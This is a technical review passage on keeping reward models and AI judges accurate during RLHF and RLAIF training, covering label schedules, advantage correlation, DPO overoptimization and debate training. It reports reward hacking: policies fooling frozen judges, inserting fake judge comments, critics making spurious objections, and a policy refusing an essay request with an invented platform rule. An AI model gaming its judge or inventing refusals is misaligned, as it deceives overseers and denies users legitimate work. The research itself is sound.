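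Earlier continuous methods had a serious weakness: the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues prevented it with a small change to the training signal. For a pair of outputs, Y and Y′, the signal for Y had been the predicted probability that the overseer prefers Y, minus one half. They added a small constant, ε:

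signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

If the probability is 0.7, the original signals for the two outputs are 0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.05, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so training pushes the better output up more strongly than it pushes the worse one down.

With continuous updates, training on fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training on 200,000. But that version also chose which pairs to label by how uncertain the reward model was about them, so the tenfold saving isn't due to continuous updates alone. The predicted thousandfold saving with a million labels is extrapolated from the fitted curves. Unlike a team of engineers, the simulated overseer also answered immediately and provided the final evaluation.

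### When mistakes can wait for a correction

The strongest theoretical case for continuing to collect labels concerns low-stakes decisions. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage adds up, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate every new kind of output.

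Christiano states the goal as keeping the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ · k · √T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Suppose a policy writes a million summaries, each can cause a loss of at most 1 unit, and k is 100. Ignoring the constant, the limit on the total loss is 100,000 units, or 0.1 per summary. For 100 million summaries, the limit is a million units, or 0.01 per summary, so it grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

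The mathematics guarantees this kind of limit only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. The argument also assumes a correct objective, and fresh labels don't correct a mistake that most overseers share. Christiano makes the related point that the situation can still deteriorate badly through thousands of small steps if people don't understand what the system is doing.

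The argument gives no protection against rare, irreversible failures. Suppose an AI agent operates floodgates, takes 1,000 actions a day, and wrecks a gate once in 10,000 actions, or about every ten days. If engineers label a random 1% of its actions, they will wait 1,000 days on average before labelling one of these failures, and by then the agent will have wrecked about 100 gates. In Christiano's formula, ρ is then so large that the limit is meaningless. Labelling every action would shorten the wait, but the first label would still arrive after the first wrecked gate. The developer needs to prevent such actions, for example by requiring approval for them or testing the agent in a simulator.

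Late labels cause a milder version of the same problem, because they describe an older policy. The developer can pause policy training and ask for 1,000 labels at a time, which ten engineers could finish in about nine days. The labels would then describe the policy at the start of the next round, but some computers would sit idle during the pause.

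## Setting how often the overseer is consulted, and on which outputs

A developer who labels in rounds has to decide how many labels to buy before training, how long to train before buying more, and which outputs to send to the overseer. Ye and Benton's experiments are the most direct guide to the first two decisions. They compared several schedules on the same tasks by measuring how much of the gain from full expert supervision each one kept.

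### Training, feedback and a new proxy

Their loop starts with a proxy reward model, which can be a language model with a grading prompt. The policy trains against it until overoptimization begins, or for a fixed number of steps meant to end before then. The expert then writes feedback on a fresh sample of the policy's outputs, the developer uses the feedback to update the proxy, and training continues from the latest policy.

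Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story and then scored it from 0 to 100. In the planning task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment that would take one researcher about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a report on each plan and scored it on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher. Each label was therefore a written judgement and a score for a single output, rather than a choice between two outputs.

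The simplest updates changed only the proxy's prompt. In one version, a language model compared the proxy's critiques with the expert's, looked for blind spots and wrote a new grading rubric. Another put outputs that the expert had graded into the prompt as examples. These methods recovered up to 35% of the performance gap, using 50 times fewer expert labels for Qwen and 30 times fewer for Haiku than training directly on the expert's scores. For Qwen, this was much more than the 8% it recovered by grading its own stories. But Haiku had already recovered 39% with no expert feedback, so the prompt updates generally gained nothing there.

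Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores worked much better:

| Policy | Schedule | Labels before training | Steps between updates | Labels per update | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | All |
| Qwen3-8B | Light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | All |
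| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | All |

Qwen recovered the whole gap with a third as many labels as direct training, and 80% of the gap with as few as a twentieth as many. Haiku recovered the whole gap with a tenth as many. Each training step for Qwen used 64 stories, so under the ultra-light schedule the policy wrote 32,000 stories between updates, and the expert judged about one in 21. Under the heavy schedule, the expert judged about one in five.

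Qwen's light schedule used three times as many labels as the ultra-light one and did no better. The ultra-light proxy partly made up for having fewer labels by training on them nine times instead of three. Training also became unstable in the later rounds of both schedules. Ye and Benton think better settings might have prevented this, so 80% may not be the best result possible with 3,000 initial labels. They ran each method with only one or two random seeds, and results varied noticeably even between runs with identical data. Small differences between methods could therefore be due to chance, though the difference between 8% and 80% is too large for that.

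The initial set of expert labels can't be very small, because fine-tuning on a few labels made Qwen's proxy agree with the expert less than it had with a prompt alone. It took somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 labels to improve agreement. Later batches can be smaller because the proxy already grades reasonably well.

### How long to train between updates

The fine-tuned proxies withstood overoptimization long enough for Ye and Benton to update them at fixed intervals, and the results didn't depend much on the interval within a reasonable range. Fixed intervals save labels, because detecting overoptimization requires the expert to judge more outputs. But an interval that suits one policy may be too long for another, since overoptimization was more sudden with Haiku than with Qwen.

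Raychev and colleagues also found that the larger policies peaked earlier when trained against the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. A policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended around step 460. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that policy size hardly affected when the peak came, but they measured this in KL divergence, not training steps. These are single runs too, but a developer who switches to a stronger policy should probably start with a shorter interval between consultations.

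Ye and Benton also restarted training from the starting policy against each successive proxy from their Qwen runs. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first, which had seen only the starting policy's stories, did not. Near the starting policy, all of them agreed with the expert about equally well. The later ones were better only after several hundred steps, so a test on the starting policy's outputs would have missed the difference. This supports Wolf and colleagues' advice to restart the policy after updating the reward model. However, the later proxies had also trained on more labels, so fresh outputs may not explain all of the improvement.

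### Scores wear out sooner than written feedback

Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict the expert's scores, using as many labels as in the heavy schedule but discarding the critiques. The policy began to overoptimize against this proxy within 200 steps of every update. Each update sharply improved the proxy's agreement with the expert on the current policy's stories, but the improvement disappeared within a few hundred steps.

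A likely reason is that a score alone is consistent with too many explanations. For example, an expert might mark down stories in which the narrator spells out the moral, and most of these stories might contain the phrase "I realised". A proxy trained only on the scores can fit them by penalizing the phrase. The policy then learns to drop the phrase but still spells out the moral. A critique that names the fault rules out the phrase as the explanation, along with many other possibilities.

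The experiment doesn't prove this, because the two proxies also graded differently. Only one wrote a critique before giving a score, and that extra reasoning might have helped even if the expert had never explained anything.

In another experiment, Ye and Benton found that the expert's scores added little. They gave the proxy the expert's feedback as a hint, had it write its own assessment, discarded any assessment that mentioned the hint, and fine-tuned the proxy on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap with as few labels as the ultra-light schedule, whether or not the hint included the expert's score. That is good news for human overseers, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a summary than to score consistently on a 100-point scale for weeks.

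Lai and colleagues found that written reasons are less useful if they are never checked during training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem and describes reversing it by adding a reward for agreement with people's reasons. Policies trained with the resulting judge improved by 7% on creative writing. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had learned from verdicts alone. Policies trained against them lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained against answer-only judges.

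Good critiques take time to write, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to make a small number go further. They had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict. From the critiques, one helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper checked the judge's critique against the list and counted the points it matched (m), missed (u) and got wrong (e). The quality of the critique was then

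q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches four points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 8/11, or 0.73. The judge earned 1 plus a multiple of q for a correct verdict, and got no credit for q if the verdict was wrong. On the comparisons without human critiques, the first helper kept learning by trying to write lists that ranked critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

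This approach beat training on verdicts alone on seven reward model benchmarks, with two base models. The result suggests that a developer doesn't need to collect a critique with every label, though the benchmarks don't test whether a policy could train against these judges for longer.

### Tracking the proxy with advantage correlation

Developers want to know whether a proxy is still useful before the policy gets worse. Ye and Benton tracked how closely the proxy's advantages (scores relative to the policy's average for the same prompt) correlated with the expert's.

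Write R_exp for the expert's score, and A_exp and A_pr for the advantages under the expert and the proxy. Training on the proxy makes outputs with positive A_pr more likely. In a small step of size η, the probability of output y changes by roughly

Δπ(y|x) ≈ η · π(y|x) · A_pr(x, y)

Multiplying each change by the expert's score, and adding up over outputs, gives the change in the expert's average score:

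η · E[R_exp · A_pr] = η · E[A_exp · A_pr]

The two sides are equal because A_pr averages zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's average from R_exp makes no difference. The expert's average score should therefore rise if the two advantages tend to have the same sign. Dividing by their standard deviations for each prompt, and averaging over prompts, gives the advantage correlation:

ρ = E_x[ E_y[A_exp · A_pr] / (σ(A_exp) · σ(A_pr)) ]

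Suppose the expert scores four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy scores them 80, 60, 70 and 50. The expert's advantages are 15, 5, −5 and −15, and the proxy's are 15, −5, 5 and −15. The average product is 100 and both variances are 125, so the correlation is 0.8. The proxy's scores are 10 points too high on average, but this doesn't matter because training uses only the differences between the stories' scores.

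Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 samples to measure the correlation precisely. With 100 independent samples, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily be measured as anything from 0.1 to 0.5. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 0.24 to 0.36.

Even a precise measurement of the correlation can mislead, because in later rounds the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's ratings were falling. Ye and Benton used the same approximation to predict how the ratings would change, and it nearly always predicted a rise, even during declines. Around step 560 of a Qwen run, a more exact version based on gradients did predict a decline, but a much smaller one than occurred.

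The approximation describes only the next small step of training, starting from the policy's current outputs. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can fall much faster than it rises, because a policy can suddenly become incoherent, start inventing facts or write far too much. A sample taken just before the change contains few such outputs, so the correlation still looks high. Dividing by the standard deviations also gives equal weight to a prompt whose stories are all about equally good and one whose stories range from terrible to excellent.

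The correlation is more useful for comparisons. If two proxies are built in similar ways, the one with the higher correlation is usually the better choice. The correlation tends to fall during training, and it falls faster for proxies that are easier to exploit, so a steep decline is a reason to update the proxy sooner.

### Choosing which outputs to label

In Ye and Benton's experiments, choosing uncertain or disputed outputs for the overseer to label did no better than choosing at random. Both methods are forms of active selection, which sends the overseer the outputs whose labels should be most informative. The aim is to avoid labeling outputs that the proxy already judges correctly.

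Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reached a similar conclusion with online DPO. Their method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. Across policies with up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, it gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random pairs. It also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. That slowdown is serious when an AI judge answers in seconds, but matters much less when an engineer needs half an hour for each label.

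Active selection did help Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed when trained to be harmless. When pairs were chosen at random, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, mostly because a few runs collapsed. Its accuracy hardly changed with active selection.

Other researchers have found large savings. Asghari and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each predicting the overseer's choice, and had the overseer label the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt about classifying a comment as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs this way worked substantially better than choosing them at random under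 the same continuous training.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got their best results from a different rule. They collected answers from 30 language models and labelled one pair per prompt, with another model as the overseer. They then used each set of labels to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The gains below are in percentage points over the untrained model, on four general tests for the policy and on *RewardBench 2* for the reward model:

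| Pairs labelled | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted gap in quality, with some randomness | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing 5,000 to 10,000 pairs by either of the large-gap rules produced a better policy than using 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to do as well as those trained on a full set chosen without active selection. Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than choosing at random. It made little difference to the reward model, whose score on *RewardBench 2* changed by less than the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise.

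These results conflict less than they seem to. A label on an uncertain pair can give a reward model new information, but DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, and the policy learns little from two answers of similar quality. Asghari and colleagues avoided this problem by using the uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then training the policy mostly on the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. The source of the answers probably matters too. Thirty models of different strengths produce many pairs with a large gap in quality, while answers from one policy tend to be closer. This may be why Oh and colleagues gained so little from choosing pairs with large differences.

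*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues for labelling close pairs only when the reward model can't yet tell which answer is better. Suppose the model estimates that A leads B by between 0.5 and 3 points, and that C's lead over D is between −0.2 and 0.3. The first estimate is much less precise, but A is almost certainly better than B. A label on C and D is more useful because it could settle which answer is better. Methods based on this idea needed fewer labels in tests of reward model accuracy and best-of-n sampling.

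Their theory assumes that labels follow a fixed preference model. Real overseers make the most mistakes on pairs that look close, and if those mistakes are biased in the same direction, active selection will collect more of them. Active selection also makes the labelled set unrepresentative. Developers can use a random sample to estimate how good the policy's outputs are on average and how well the proxy judges them, but they can't do this with a sample of the hardest cases unless they correct for the selection. This is a good reason for a developer with few labels to choose most of them at random.

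Developers can also use the reward model's uncertainty to decide when to bypass it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes sending the pairs the reward model is uncertain about to a stronger judge and using the judge's answers directly in the policy update. The reward model learns from these answers only if the developer also trains it on them. The method needs an overseer who can answer during training, so it would suit an AI judge better than a team of engineers.

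### Adapting the reward model without new labels

The overseer would have less to do if a reward model could adapt to the policy by itself. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) proposed R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. They found that hidden states in the later layers were more alike for two answers with the same preference label than for two with different labels, so the states contain some information about quality.

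R2M adds a small component that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's representation of the answer. After each policy update, R2M pairs the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and trains the reward model to prefer the first. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores. Only the added component and the final scoring layer change, so the updates take little compute.

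R2M raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm, from 28.4% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot test that corrects for length. It raised a smaller policy's win rate on Reddit summaries from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise gave a win rate of 25.4% on AlpacaEval 2, lower than training without R2M.

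R2M gets its new training pairs from the reward model's own scores, so an update can strengthen a mistake such as overrating long summaries. The hidden states may help the reward model apply what it learned from labels to unfamiliar outputs, but they can't show whether an engineer would reject the new summaries. The accuracy test also used a fixed dataset, not outputs from late in training. R2M might let a developer wait longer between batches of labels, but developers shouldn't use it to skip batches until someone has tested this with an independent overseer.

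### A schedule for 6,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 6,000 written judgements of flood summaries. At 50 dollars each they cost 300,000 dollars, twice the earlier labelling budget. If each training step uses 64 summaries, as in the Qwen experiments, a run of 1,500 steps produces 96,000 summaries, and the engineers judge one in 16. A reasonable plan is:

| Training step | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
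| Before training | 3,000 | Train the first proxy |
| 250 | 100 | Check the average rating |
| 500 | 1,000 | Measure the advantage correlation, then update the proxy |
| 750 | 100 | Check the average rating |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Measure the advantage correlation, then update the proxy |
| 1,250 | 100 | Check the average rating |
| 1,500 | 700 | Compare the final policy with the best earlier version on 350 prompts |

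The initial 3,000 labels match the smallest set that worked for Ye and Benton. Each batch of 1,000 is used to test the old proxy before it is used to train the new one. The old proxy wasn't trained on those summaries, so the developer doesn't have to buy separate labels to measure the correlation. The engineers should judge several summaries per report, for example four for each of 250 reports, because advantages compare outputs for the same prompt. The developer should choose the summaries at random and train each new proxy on all the labels so far.

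The small checks only need to catch a serious decline. If ratings of individual summaries have a standard deviation of 12 points, 100 new ratings are enough to estimate the change in the average since the last large batch to within about 2.5 points. If the average has fallen while the proxy reward has risen, the developer should return to an earlier saved version and run the next update earlier than planned. If the average is still rising at step 500 and the correlation remains high, the next interval can be longer. The final comparison measures the win rate to within about five percentage points.

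If the final policy is disappointing but the last proxy still matches the engineers' judgments well, the developer can train the starting policy again against that proxy. This requires computing time but no new training labels, although the developer would have to hold back some of the last 700 labels to check the result.

The updates in this plan are smaller than any that Ye and Benton tested, and their evidence comes from only two tasks. Their expert was a language model that followed the same instructions every time and wrote a long critique of each output. Ten engineers will apply different standards, and in half an hour each may have time to check the output and write only a few sentences of feedback. The developer could have two engineers judge the same 100 summaries before training starts. If their ratings barely agree, it would be better to fix the instructions before buying the other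 2,900 labels.

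## Training without a separate reward model

Every schedule so far puts a learned reward model between the overseer and the policy, and uses much of the labelling budget to keep that model accurate. Developers can instead train the policy directly on preference labels, as in DPO, or have an AI judge score every output during training. Both methods remove a step that can lose information, but the policy still trains on an imperfect measure of quality, and experiments with both have found policies that exploit it.

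### The reward inside DPO

DPO's implicit reward for a summary is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing it to the starting policy's. If β is 0.1 and training has made summary A eight times as likely and summary B half as likely, their implicit rewards are 0.21 and −0.07. The difference of 0.28 corresponds to a predicted 57% chance that the overseer will choose A.

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for summaries A and B. If both summaries become 100 times less likely, each reward falls by 0.46 and the loss stays the same. The lost probability goes to other summaries, including ones nobody has labelled.

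Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three possible answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Applied to the flood report, suppose one engineer prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has labelled C. If the starting policy wrote A and B equally often, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that writes A and B half the time each reaches that minimum, but so does one that writes C 99% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. A separate reward model might overrate C too, but PPO would sample and score C before making it common, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset never samples or scores it.

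The same team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on preferences between Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with the ones in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as it does with a separate reward model. With weak penalties, performance peaked after only a quarter of the data and then declined.

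Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well. The results are therefore better evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases than that they follow any particular formula.

The smallest policy began to overoptimize almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered, but they used a separate reward model. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, which probably explains the difference. The smaller policies' implicit rewards also correlated more strongly with response length. A length penalty did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. IPO did better, perhaps because its loss is lowest at a fixed difference between the two responses' rewards,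 while DPO's loss keeps falling as the difference widens.

DPO also makes it harder to decide when to stop training. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among policies of the same size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs nor the training loss was clearly related to the policy's win rate. A developer therefore still needs the overseer, or some other outside judge, to compare saved versions of the policy.

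### Preference training with a live judge

One problem with ordinary DPO is that its labels describe outputs from an earlier policy. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried online DPO instead, with a much larger language model as the judge. They showed the judge each pair in both orders to cancel any preference based on an answer's position.

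On Reddit summaries, the win rate of ordinary DPO dropped sharply around step 3,500, while the online version kept improving. Human raters preferred the online policy's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline policy's in 8%, and called the rest ties. The offline labels came from people and the online ones from the large model, so some of the gain may come from the change of overseer.

A live judge is also easy to redirect. When Guo and colleagues prompted the judge to prefer shorter answers, the policy's average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and its answers were still better than the starting policy's. A developer using a separate reward model would have had to collect new labels and retrain that model.

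Online DPO doesn't prevent policies from exploiting the judge. Raychev and colleagues found that their policies' stories got worse while their own judge's ratings rose. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carefully tuned PPO can also outperform DPO on harder preference data, especially when the policy needs to explore.

### Asking a judge to score every output

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI judge's labels instead of people's. The usual version still trains a reward model on those labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tried skipping the reward model and using the judge's scores directly as the reward.

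Their judge rated each output from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of using only the rating it wrote. If the judge gives 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. Two summaries that would both have received a 7 can therefore get slightly different rewards. This matters for algorithms such as GRPO, which learn only from differences in reward within a group of answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives every answer in a group the same reward, in which case GRPO learns nothing from the group.

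To compare training with and without a reward model fairly, Lee and colleagues used the same small judge for both. In one run, the judge labelled pairs of summaries, and a reward model of the same size trained on the labels. In the other, the judge scored the policy's outputs directly. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the reward model to the starting policy 68% of the time, and the one trained on direct scores 74% of the time. When they compared the two trained policies, they preferred the one trained on direct scores 60% of the time.

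Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: direct scoring avoids the errors a reward model makes in imitating the judge, and it avoids staleness, since a general-purpose judge doesn't depend on labels on the starting policy's outputs. The experiment can't separate these effects. The judge also compared pairs in one run and rated single outputs in the other, which could have affected the results by itself.

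In the same experiments, a much larger judge agreed with human choices 78.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the small one. But policies trained with a reward model beat the starting policy 71% of the time when the reward model learned from the large judge's labels and 68% when it learned from the small judge's, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 15-point gain in label accuracy had a smaller measured effect than using the small judge directly, without a reward model. In a separate test, more accurate labels did produce a significantly better policy, so this result does not hold in general.

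The obvious drawback is the compute needed to judge every output. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used 32 GPUs to train a policy and another 32 to run judges that reason before scoring. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours. Judging pairs instead of single outputs made training about six times slower on the same hardware.

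A developer who removes the reward model usually replaces the human overseer with an AI judge too, because paying engineers to score outputs during training would be far too expensive. Like a reward model's score, the judge's score predicts what a more trusted overseer would say. Wang and colleagues similarly note in their survey that a policy trained with AI feedback relies on another model's approximation of human values and can learn to exploit that model's blind spots.

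### Policies that fool a frozen judge

A judge that doesn't change during training is called frozen. It can't become stale in quite the way a narrow reward model can, but the policy can exploit its mistakes throughout training.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly small policies find those mistakes. The policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and solved school maths problems. A frozen judge saw each solution without the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. These are the results for the smaller policy after 150 steps:

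| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Correct answers | No judge | 33% → 32% |

The last row shows that this policy didn't clearly improve even when the reward was perfect. The larger policy gained about five points from training on correct answers, but no judge raised its average accuracy by more than four points at any stage.

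The judges often accepted wrong solutions from the policies because the work looked ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang asked whether a judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy matters more. More accurate judges were fooled less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy, but a larger lead didn't reliably help. The small policy fooled a judge six times its size, and did so 3.5 times sooner than the larger policy fooled a judge five times its size. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one included a judge smaller than the policy. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo and Qwen judges also behaved very differently, so a developer can't choose a judge by size alone.

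With more capable judges, policies have found much stranger tricks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, a large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge. The experimenters trained smaller judges to predict its scores, so these were learned predictors too, but some also learned to imitate its written reasoning. They then trained policies against each kind:

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policy's gold score late in training |
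|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's grading rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, learned to reason from correct scores alone | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, also imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose very high |

Agreement, measured on a scale where 100 is perfect, poorly predicted which judge would train a high-scoring policy. The last judge seemed successful until the experimenters read its policy's outputs. When asked for a short essay on personal habits, the policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and then praised the refusal as correct. The experimenters inspected more than 100 outputs, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them.

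The gold judge gave these outputs high scores, and several attempts to fix this by adding warnings to its instructions failed. Training on the gold judge's scores instead of the smaller judge's would therefore still have rewarded these outputs. GPT-4.1, judging a public creative writing test, also preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The policy's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before increasing sharply, so a shorter trial run could have missed the problem.

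### Training a critic alongside the policy

A frozen judge might be harder to fool if someone pointed out mistakes in the answers it judges. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy solved competition-style maths problems with known answers, but neither model saw those answers during training. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

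In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If the solution received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The same model played both policy and critic, with different prompts, and improved in both roles during training. The critic is needed only for training, after which the developer keeps only the policy's first answers.

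Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to add comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, such comments did not appear late in training, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

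#### How well the judge held up

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the correct answers. TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the policy then learns to make wrong solutions more convincing, the judge might accept all 70 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The policy's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.97 although it solves no more problems, and the MCC falls to 0.27. The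 judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 73%, because most solutions are right and a judge that accepts nearly all of them is usually correct.

In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

#### How much of the gap debate recovered

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The performance gap recovered is

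(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The recovered share is sensitive to small errors because the whole gap is less than five points. Only one run used the correct answers. If that run's true peak were a point higher, the recovered share would be 37%, and if it were a point lower, the share would be 57%.

The comparison of peaks also leaves out what may be the larger benefit of debate, which is that the policy stays close to its best as training continues. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to find each peak, but a developer wouldn't have those answers on the tasks that need a judge. The developer could easily train the baseline past its peak without noticing.

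The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was also much smaller when the policy was rewarded by the judge than when it was rewarded for correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit the same weakness in a judge on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A policy could therefore learn an exploit on a few prompts and use it on most others.

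### Keeping the critic honest enough

The critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won on nearly every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. All three worked about equally well for the policy's accuracy. The limits applied only to what the judge saw, so the critic could still reason privately at any length.

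They did not make the critic honest. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, so it learned to attack them under either prompt. It complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, and at 150 words it became more aggressive and used bold type. A short limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. On the flood report, 100 words would be enough to point to page 612, but perhaps not to explain why the hydrology there contradicts the summary.

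A second round of debate, in which the policy replied to the critique, helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues made the judge easier to fool by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The reply then brought accuracy almost back to the level the stronger judge reached with one critique. With the stronger judge, the reply made no difference.

Simpler alternatives failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led the policy to exploit the judge faster. Asking the policy to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Using critics that weren't trained alongside the policy worked no better than using no critic.

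Debate also takes more compute. Every solution needs a critique, and only about half of each training batch improves the policy's solutions, because the rest trains the critic. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so the policy took more steps to reach its peak. Using one model for both roles may make them interfere with each other, but using two would take twice the memory.

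#### A similar experiment in which the critic fooled the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on maths with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. It attacked correct solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions.

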